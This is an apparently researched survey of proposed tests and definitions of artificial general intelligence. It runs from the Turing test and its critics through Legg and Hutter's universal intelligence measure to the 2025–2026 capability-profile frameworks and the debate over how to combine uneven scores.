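Turing did not say that every intelligent machine would pass his test, so according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the charge that it is unfair to non-human minds is beside the point. But Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, whom the encyclopedia cites, call passing necessary for intelligence, though not sufficient. A criterion for AGI that required a pass would face the same charge of unfairness.

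In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French argues that anything that passes the Turing test must be intelligent, but that the test detects only human intelligence, shaped by a particular culture. He compares it to a test for flight devised by two philosophers on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The philosophers cannot agree on a definition of flight, so they watch a seagull and a candidate machine on radar screens and certify that the machine can fly only if they cannot tell which is which. Anything that passes this Seagull Test surely flies, but helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail it even though they fly too.

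French's main evidence comes from what he calls subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". A judge could measure such reaction times in a group of people the day before the test and then see which witness comes closer to their average. The judge could do the same with ratings of "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, or dry leaves as a hiding place. Most people find "Flugblogs" awful and "Flugly" rather sweet, although no dictionary contains either word.

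French also does not think the organisers could simply ban such questions, because making analogies and sorting things into categories are part of intelligence and depend on the same associations. The body affects them too. He imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would experience bicycles, long trousers and crowded corridors very differently. Enough questions would expose it, even though nobody would think it less intelligent for having eyes there.

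French predicted that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass a Turing test. The computer scientist Peter Turney disputed this in 2001 with a program that searched 350 million web pages for words that tend to occur together. He claimed that it could find human-like answers to subcognitive questions. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reported that the program failed even on simple ones. Language models have since learned much more from text than which words occur together, and some have passed a Turing test without having experienced the world as people do.

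These passes count against French's prediction, but they do not refute it for the kind of test he had in mind, in which the judge systematically compares the witnesses' answers with ratings already collected from a sample of people. The judges in the recent experiments had only their own impressions. Zhao and colleagues' statistical model picked up differences that people made little use of, which suggests that judges with such data would catch more machines. French's point about necessity does not depend on whether they would, because a system could do excellent work in medicine or engineering and still have odd opinions about cereal names.

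An able system might also fail because it doesn't hide its superhuman skills. To pass, it has to slow down and make plausible mistakes, as in Turing's addition example, even though speed and accuracy raise the score in most tests of ability. McDermott notes that even the lookup table would need to store the timing of each character, because Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

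A system must also deceive to pass. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a machine that refused, for moral reasons, to lie would fail as soon as the judge asked, "Are you a machine?" The human witness can help the judge by answering the same question truthfully. Honesty about being an AI is desirable in a product and does not obviously indicate a lack of ability.

GPT-4.5's dependence on its persona shows that failing a Turing test is only loosely related to ability. The network and what it had learned were the same with and without the persona. The instructions changed how human the model seemed, but hardly anyone would say they made it generally intelligent. Intelligent beings with a way of life different from ours could also fail because they have no interest in games of pretence, or because their conversations follow customs that a human judge finds bizarre.

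### Searle's Chinese room

The most famous objection to the Turing test, John Searle's Chinese room (1980), concerns understanding rather than breadth of ability. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules and passes back answers that a native speaker would accept, without understanding a word. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, since a computer also just follows rules for handling symbols. Many critics reply that the person and rulebook together might understand Chinese even though the person does not. Both sides assume that the room gives good answers, and Searle could allow it to answer questions on every subject without weakening his argument. If he is right, a system might match the whole range of human abilities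 and still understand nothing. That would matter a great deal to anyone who uses "AGI" to mean a machine with a mind, but it would not show that the system was bad at any task.

### Two proposed repairs

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace Test as a replacement for the Turing test that a system could not pass by trickery. It is named after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who held that a computing machine could not originate anything. To pass, a system must produce something, such as a story, that its designers cannot explain through its design. The system must be able to repeat the process, so the result of a random hardware fault doesn't count.

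The test's result depends on what the designers know as well as on what the system can do. It would be remarkable if a program made of hand-written rules produced an output that its author could not explain. But developers can rarely trace how a large neural network's billions of adjustable values produced a particular sentence, so a dull limerick might pass as easily as a great novel. If a general account of how the network was trained counts as an explanation, perhaps nothing would pass. The test also looks for originality, which a system could show in one field while being useless in all others.

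The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a robot must be indistinguishable from a person in how it perceives and acts in the world as well as in what it says. He ranks the ordinary test, which he compares to exchanging letters with a pen pal, below this one. Higher levels in his ranking would also require a machine's internal workings to match a person's, but he considers that more than cognitive science needs.

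The Total Turing Test covers physical skills that text leaves out, but it demands even closer human likeness. A system that could run a laboratory through twenty mechanical arms would fail because no person has twenty arms. French objected in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) that the standard test was already too hard and too human-centred, so nobody needed a stronger version. Adding a body also doesn't answer Block's logical point, because he argues that sense organs could deliver only a finite number of distinguishable signals in a given time. In principle, programmers could therefore list a response to every sequence of sights and sounds, and an unintelligent robot could look up its movements as the original machine looked up its sentences.

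### Comparison with a test for general intelligence

A test for general intelligence has to measure the breadth and level of a system's abilities, whether or not the system seems human. The table compares such a test with an ordinary Turing test, using examples from the benchmarks and proposals that the AGI Society collected.

| | Turing test | Test for general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Whether judges can tell the system from a person | How many kinds of task the system can do, and how well |
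| Who judges | People, usually without special training | A scoring rule or expert graders, often with a human baseline |
| Duration | Usually 5 to 15 minutes; two hours per interview in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet | As long as the tasks take |
| Learning during the test | Only if the judge teaches something new | Essential in some tests, such as the unexplained games of ARC-AGI-3 |
| Tools and physical action | None visible to the judge; text only | Depends on the test: ordinary software in OSWorld 2.0, a robot in the coffee-making test |
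| Exceeding people | Counts against the system if the judge notices | Counts for the system, or makes no difference above the threshold |

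## Performance across all possible tasks: universal intelligence

Anyone who designs a test for general intelligence has to choose its tasks, and critics can object that the choice favours one kind of system. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid this objection by counting every task that a computer could set. Legg suggested the name AGI, and the proposal builds on Hutter's earlier theory of an ideal agent. They condensed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this definition into a formula that gives any agent, human or not, a single score.

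### The formula

In Legg and Hutter's setting, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any game or problem can be described this way. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

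The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ,π)

where the sum runs over all environments μ. The terms have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that selects the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that produces the next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer can simulate, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1.
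- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. A random string of that length almost certainly has high complexity, because no short program prints it.

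The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test is supposed to answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter consider preferring the simpler rule part of intelligence, so they chose weights that reward it on average.

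An intelligent agent can still fail in a particular case. In one thought experiment, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player says "yes", but will shoot the player for a thirteenth "yes". An intelligent player dies, while one who doesn't see the pattern may survive by luck. Such accidents have little effect on a universal intelligence score because it sums performance over all environments.

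A narrow system gets a low score. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has little weight because it is fairly complex. Deep Blue fails at nearly everything else. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic program, which records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, would outscore it. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score, though no real computer could run it. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, treats simpler ones as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

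### An example with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist does perfectly in A and badly in the other two, while a generalist does moderately well in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Weight after swapping A and C | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
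|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.6 |

With the original weights, the specialist scores 0.5 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.55 and the generalist scores 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525, so the specialist wins. After the swap, the specialist scores 0.125 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.175, while the generalist still scores 0.525. The ranking has reversed, although both agents behave as before.

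### Dependence on the reference machine

Such a swap is possible because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, a computer that can run any program, but there are infinitely many such machines. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example of a machine that resembles Lisp, a programming language that handles lists well. Environments built from lists have short programs on this machine, so they get more weight. On a machine like Prolog, a language for logic, environments with logical rules would get more weight instead.

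The choice of machine can greatly change the weights, although mathematicians often treat it as harmless. Any of these machines can imitate another using a translator program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the translator's length. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a translator of only 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of up to 1,024. Legg and Hutter concede that rankings can change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine is simple.

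Hutter himself later helped prove how large the effect can be. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which the first action AIXI would take leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. Some reference machines give this environment nearly all the weight, so AIXI scores almost 0 on them. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, also scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

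Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. A defender of the measure would like to exclude such machines, but nobody has found a definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines simulate each other, but his calculation has no stable solution. One could require a short translator to some standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard. Still, Leike and Hutter's result concerns the worst case, and rankings might vary much less between ordinary programming languages.

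The steep weighting makes the problem worse. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, calculate that the 16 or so simplest environments carry about 95% of the weight, and scores in such tiny environments depend heavily on the machine. They add that a genius who is bad at simple things would get a low score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that environments with a complexity of 100 or less determine the score almost completely, although almost all environments are more complex. Legg and Hutter's measure includes every computable task, but most of them hardly affect the score.

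### Computability and reward

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because finding the shortest program for an environment would require ruling out every shorter one. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter reply that they offer a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of a random sequence. Statisticians cannot check a sequence for every possible pattern, so they check for many and accept that they may miss one. The reply is fair, but somebody still has to design a test and make the choices that involves.

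Another objection is that there is more to intelligence than collecting reward. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without any goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. Similarly, they consider understanding, consciousness and creativity relevant only if they affect performance. They would even accept Block's lookup table as intelligent if it did well in enough environments. Leike and Hutter show that a table could do so in principle, because if distant rewards are given little weight, an agent that has memorised AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period scores almost as well as AIXI.

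That position is reasonable if AGI is about what a system can do. Legg and Hutter's decision to ignore computing effort is more questionable. They argue that we would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that ignoring effort makes building an intelligent system look easier than it is, because the builder could rely on trying every possibility. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards fast learning from data, but François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, proposed a rival measure that also accounts for a system's prior knowledge.

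### No free lunch

Weighting all tasks equally, instead of favouring simple ones, would make every system score the same. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, the first of which Wolpert proved in the 1990s. As Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems.

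For example, suppose a hidden rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of four objects, so there are 16 possible rules. A learner sees the values of three objects and has to predict the fourth. Two rules fit what it has seen, one giving 0 for the fourth object and the other giving 1. If all rules count equally, every learner, however clever, will be right half the time on average.

Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation, testing each on data held back from training and keeping the best. Wolpert concludes that keeping the *worst* would work just as well, averaged over all problems. He uses this even average to show that a method's success depends on how well it fits the problems that actually occur, not because he believes all problems are equally likely. A claim that one method is better therefore needs an assumption about which problems occur.

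Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply to their measure, because it weights tasks unevenly. Favouring simplicity is an assumption of the kind Wolpert describes, though possibly a good one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share much structure and tend to be much simpler than random ones, so a preference for simplicity can be enough for learning. Wolpert objects to presenting such arguments as refutations of his theorems, because they assume which problems are likely.

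Even if simple problems are more common, simplicity is only a rough guide to which problems people care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of the Earth do better there than AIXI, and that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI. A special-purpose driving system would be safer, though useless in most other environments. Any measure of breadth therefore requires choosing tasks or weights, such as a list of human abilities or a preference for short programs.

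### Attempts at a usable test

José Hernández-Orallo had already built a test from related ideas in the late 1990s. His C-test asks people to continue series of letters, such as "a, d, g, j", and sets the difficulty of each series using a computable version of Kolmogorov complexity. People's scores correlated strongly with their IQ scores. But other researchers later showed that a specialised program could do reasonably well on some standard IQ tests, and he and David Dowe concluded that the C-test captured only part of intelligence.

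Their 2010 anytime test adapts Legg and Hutter's scheme to test people, animals and machines of any speed in interactive environments. Their complexity measure adds a penalty for slow programs, which makes the measure computable. They also exclude environments in which the agent's actions stop making a difference, and let rewards range from −1 to 1, balanced so that an agent acting at random averages 0. In one sample environment, the agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid and earns more the closer it is to an object called Good and the further it is from one called Evil.

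The test starts with the simplest environments and a time limit of perhaps a microsecond. The time allowed grows by half after every environment, while the complexity adapts to the agent's rewards. An average reward of 0.5 in one environment raises the complexity of the next by 25%, and −0.5 lowers it by 25%. The examiner can stop at any moment and use the average reward so far as the score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

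Hernández-Orallo and Dowe published the design without testing it on anyone. The anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page describes the follow-up work, whose long-term aim was to measure apes, humans and machines on one scale. Legg and Veness summarise early experiments with a simplified version of the test, in which people did no better than Q-learning, a simple method that learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. They suspect that the environments consisted of random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. If so, the test avoided a bias towards humans but left out most of what people are good at.

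Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. A random generator produces short programs more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate K. They discarded programs that ran too long and reversed the rewards in half the trials so that random behaviour would score 0.

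Legg and Veness tested a handful of learning programs, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the programs ranked in the order they had expected. From worst to best, these were a random agent, an agent that ignored its observations, several versions of Q-learning, and an approximation of AIXI. The AIXI approximation learned slowly and lost its lead with fewer rounds. Small changes to the reference machine, such as allowing more symbols, barely affected the results. That is mildly reassuring, but they tried only one basic machine, and they describe it as a single data point.

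In September 2026, the AGI Society still listed the anytime test among the proposed measures. Neither that test nor Legg and Veness's settles which reference machine to use. Legg and Veness suggest that the best complex machine would closely resemble the real world, so that each challenge would come up as often as it does in reality. They chose a very simple machine because a realistic one would be far harder to build.

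## Matching the range of human abilities

Several groups base their list of tasks on what people can do, and call a system generally intelligent if it matches people across the whole range of human mental abilities. Humans are the only widely accepted example of general intelligence, and psychologists have spent more than a century classifying their mental abilities. Supporters of this approach avoid having to weight every computable task, but they must still decide which abilities to include, how to combine the scores, and which people the system should match.

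### The *Levels of AGI* grid

The team behind Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues set out in *Position* (2023), included Shane Legg. It compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and arrived at six principles for a good one:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. The system need not be conscious or think as people do.
2. Measure both generality and performance, which correspond to breadth and level.
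3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
4. Count what a system could do, even if legal or social obstacles prevent anyone from deploying it.
5. Choose tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically.
6. Describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finish line.

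The resulting grid has a column for narrow systems, a column for general ones, and a row for each level of performance. The examples are from the 2023 paper.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
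| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group. From level 2 up, this group includes only adults who have the relevant skill, so a comparison of English writing excludes people who cannot write English. An AI must reach a given level on most cognitive tasks to be rated as a general system at that level.

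In September 2023, Morris and colleagues considered the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple programming, but rated them only Emerging AGI overall because they were at the Emerging level on most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. A September 2025 revision of the paper renamed level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but kept the old ratings, so the empty cells can't be used to judge the models of 2026.

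Some disagreements about whether AGI exists arise because people have different levels of the grid in mind. Agüera y Arcas's claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI fits level 1. Legg's definition and many other early ones fit level 2, while Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4.

Nobody can apply the grid strictly, however, because it has no list of tasks. It also doesn't specify how many tasks a system must pass. Under the rating rule, a system must pass "most" tasks, but elsewhere in the paper Morris and colleagues suspect that the right share is very high, though probably below 100%. A system that passed 55% of the tasks would satisfy the rule but fall short of that share. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the framework for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five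 degrees instead. At the highest degree, a system can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

### Ten domains from intelligence research

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks's team in October 2025, bases its list of human abilities on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model behind most major intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory through factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at one memory test are usually good at others, a shared ability may explain the pattern.

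The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks's team left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain contributes up to 10 percentage points to the total.

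| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
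| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say whether the events in a video are physically possible | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

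Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each. Theory of mind means working out what other people know or want. One question asks whether a shopper who picks up a can of mouldy crisps is likely to know that they have gone mouldy. The planning example asks for a 14-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik using only the available direct flights. For adaptation, the system takes the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where it must infer an unstated rule from feedback on its choices. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation, for a total of 7 points.

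The team specified tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, and can reword questions in case the developer trained the system on them. This makes the test harder to game, but two graders may give the same system different scores. Specifying tasks also doesn't establish that a task made for people measures the same ability in a machine. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that comparisons between different families of models need separate evidence.

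### What the 2025 scores measured

GPT-5's total was 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored 0 because it could not process images or sound in this evaluation. Reasoning added 7 points, mathematics 6, and reading and writing 4.

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. The tasks include summarising the end of a novel draft that the user shared the day before, and following a user's preferences without a reminder. Hendrycks's team compares the deficit to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the context in every interaction.

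Developers could partly compensate by putting a great deal of material into a model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, or by letting it search for facts it could not reliably recall. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and warns that they make a system look more general than it is. Long context windows, for example, are expensive to run and do not scale to jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience. But under the first principle of *Levels of AGI*, it shouldn't matter whether a system remembers by changing its network or by consulting good notes. By that standard, a workaround is a weakness only where it fails in practice, as Hendrycks's team expects on long jobs.

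These scores are out of date because developers have since released much stronger models, but no total for a 2026 model appears to exist. In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* project page still gave only the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 paper's scores. In early 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd guessed in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, would beat GPT-5's score when run with an agent harness, especially on memory, but he highly doubted that it would reach 100%.

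Other evidence suggests that profiles remained uneven as models improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, describes AI capabilities as "jagged", because leading systems matched experts on difficult tests but failed at some basic tasks. In August, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several systems. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall level, but their profiles were not much more even than those of the other systems. All the systems had similar profiles, with relative strengths in factual memory, language and social cognition, and weaknesses in planning, choosing means to an end, and object permanence (understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight).

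### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a more detailed plan for measuring such profiles, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks's team, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Legg and Morris are among the co-authors.

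The plan lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Executive functions include planning, suppressing unsuitable responses and switching between ways of thinking. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

Mathematics and reading no longer have their own domains, while attention, metacognition and social cognition do. Speed is not a faculty either, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues still want testers to measure it separately. A capable but slow system could therefore lose up to 10 points under the 2025 scheme with no change to its profile of faculties.

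Testing takes place in three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that the system cannot have practised on them, and an independent party checks the tasks and results.
2. They give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These people get the same instructions and tools as the system.
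3. For each faculty, they calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms, and plot the ten results as a profile.

Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten results into a single number. They treat a score below the sample's median in any faculty as a significant weakness. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They do not say which profile would amount to AGI, and acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

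The plan applies to the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together. Including tools can make it unclear which ability a task measures. If a system looks up a historical date on the internet, for example, its answer is evidence of its ability to search, not of its memory. Burnell and colleagues would decide task by task which tools to allow.

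The paper profiles only hypothetical systems because good tests for several faculties did not exist. To encourage people to build such tests, Google DeepMind held a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, asking for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of four overall winners.

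Entries closed on 16 April, and the organisers planned to announce the results on 1 June. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by the entrant zxsimon, reports that a two-person team won a prize for its test of executive functions. Such tests fill gaps in the first stage, but a profile also requires results from the representative human sample.

### How to combine uneven scores

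Hendrycks's team adds up the points from ten equally weighted domains, which is the same as averaging the domain scores. A system that scores 90% in eight domains and 0% in the other two would average 72%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, would be 0%, because a single zero makes the product zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these two rules as members of one family, the power means:

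M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, and p controls how far a strong domain can make up for a weak one. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven scores even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. The table applies these rules to three made-up profiles.

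| Profile | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten domains at 72% | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Eight at 90%, two at 10% | 74 | 58 | 35 | 10 |
| Eight at 90%, two at 0% | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 rather than picking one rule. On this coherence-based measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati starts from an average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total, but this makes little difference.

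The treatment of zeros matters much more. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make every mean with p at or below 0 equal zero, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth of full marks, which raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 16%. If the replacement were a hundredth of full marks, the published domain scores would give a geometric mean of about 39% and a coherence-based score of about 36%. No practical test could tell whether a model has a hundredth or a millionth of a person's ability to store memories, so the figure of 24% is less precise than it looks.

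The result of a strict rule also depends on how finely testers divide an ability. GPT-5 scored 60% in auditory processing, mostly for transcribing speech, but scored zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. Fourati calculates that if these parts were scored separately and combined with a geometric mean, the result for hearing would be close to zero, even though the model's hearing would be no worse.

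Fourati also points out that GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests are not on the same scale.

### Whether strengths may offset weaknesses

The choice of mean makes no difference at the 100% threshold that Hendrycks's team set, because a system can reach it only with full marks in every domain. Superhuman mathematics cannot make up for a poor memory, because no domain is worth more than 10 points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore reads the standard as requiring parity across the whole profile, though it notes that the weights, the adapted tests and the way of combining scores are still open to discretion.

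The rule matters to anyone who uses the total to measure progress or would accept a total below 100%. With a 90% threshold, a system could pass even if it had no long-term memory storage. Hendrycks's team gives this example and recommends publishing the full profile alongside the total.

Fourati's main argument against offsetting is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning requires working memory, for example, and learning requires lasting storage, so the weakest ability can hold back the rest. *A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine limited by its worst part. Fourati adds that people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in others, which may mean the abilities reinforce each other.

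But a correlation among people need not hold for machines. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics without any long-term memory storage, so a system can fail completely in one domain and still do well in another. The argument is more convincing for long projects, which require planning, memory and learning together.

The rules also reward different improvements. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0% to 30% would add only 3 points to its average, the same as a 30-point gain in any other domain, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 54%. Scoring by the geometric mean would therefore give developers who wanted a higher score a strong reason to work on what their system cannot do.

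One argument for letting strengths offset weaknesses is that people's abilities are uneven too. Morris and colleagues observe that people are generally intelligent even though they do not perform consistently across all tasks. A deaf person might score 0% in auditory processing, and a geometric mean would then absurdly put that person's general intelligence at zero. Burnell and colleagues also allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

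People often find ways around their weaknesses. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a procrastinating student who works harder after a bad mark. Noticing the problem and changing course takes metacognition, which the paper found lacking in the models of early 2026. Averaging a system's scores across abilities counts its strengths whether or not it can use them to get around its weaknesses. A better test would be to give the system a task that exposes a weakness and see whether it copes.

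A compromise is to set a minimum for each important ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes thresholds for families of abilities, such as reasoning, learning and memory. A system's score in a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and the system has to meet the threshold in every family. Strength in one family cannot make up for failure in another, but the system need not be equally good at everything. Someone still has to decide which abilities are essential. The case for learning is much stronger than the case for hearing, since a deaf person can do most intellectual work, while a system that cannot learn will struggle with anything its builders did not foresee.

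### What "human level" means

Whether a system with uneven abilities counts as generally intelligent also depends on which people it has to match. The table compares a hypothetical system's made-up scores out of 100 with the scores of four possible comparison groups.

| Ability | System | Median adult | Well-educated adult | Expert in that field | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 96 | 40 | 55 | 80 | 90 |
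| Mathematics | 92 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 98 |
| Writing | 75 | 40 | 60 | 85 | 97 |
| Planning | 65 | 45 | 60 | 85 | 95 |
| Learning from experience | 50 | 45 | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| **Abilities matched** | | **5 of 5** | **4 of 5** | **2 of 5** | **1 of 5** |

If the criterion requires a match in every ability, this system matches only the median adult. If a match in most abilities is enough, it also matches the well-educated adult. Under either rule, it falls short of experts and the best of humanity, although it knows more facts than anyone alive.

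Few people would beat the median adult in all ten of Google DeepMind's faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. People's abilities are correlated, so the real share would be higher, but still far below half. The well-educated adult that Hendrycks's team uses as its standard would also be unusual, even among graduates. A score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every area tested, which the team distinguishes from having a college degree.

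Todd defends comparing AI systems with skilled people because employers don't hire randomly chosen people for most jobs. This makes sense for a criterion about replacing workers, but no single person is an expert in every field, so the comparison requires more of a machine than of any individual. Even level 2 of *Levels of AGI*, which requires only the median performance of skilled adults, would exclude every human if the task list included enough specialised skills.

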